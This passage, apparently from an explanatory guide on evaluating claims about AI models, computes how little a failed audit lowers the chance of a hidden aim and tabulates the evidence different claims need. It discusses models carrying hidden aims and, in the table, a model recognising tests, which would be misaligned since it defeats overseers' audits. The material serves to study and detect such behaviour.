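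It is harder still to show that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has one. They use a method that finds 58% of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The remaining chance is:

(10% × 42%) / (10% × 42% + 90%) = 4.5%

The search has roughly halved the estimated chance of a hidden aim. On the models that were hardest to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues' tools succeeded only 22% of the time on average. A method that weak would lower the chance only from 10% to 8%. Real hidden aims could also be harder to find than planted ones, because the researchers trained each planted behaviour into the model deliberately and narrowly.

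The table matches common claims to the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It fails more often for this group" | Results for each group from a representative sample, with confidence intervals | The groups may want different things, so the gap may not be due to the model |
| "It will fail about as often next month" | Past results, and good reason to expect similar users, requests and software | The supplier may update the model |
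| "This detail in the request causes the failure" | The same requests with only that detail changed | The detail may have a different effect in other requests |
| "This component causes it" | The same tasks with only that component changed, repeated often enough to rule out chance | The fault may depend on two components together |
| "The model works out its answer this way" | A description of the internal steps that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them | Another description may predict it equally well |
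| "It pursues this aim" | Behaviour in situations where rival aims would lead to different actions, supported by evidence from internals or training | The model may have recognised the tests |
| "It has no hidden aim" | Repeated searches with methods that reliably find planted aims | A real aim may be harder to find than a planted one |
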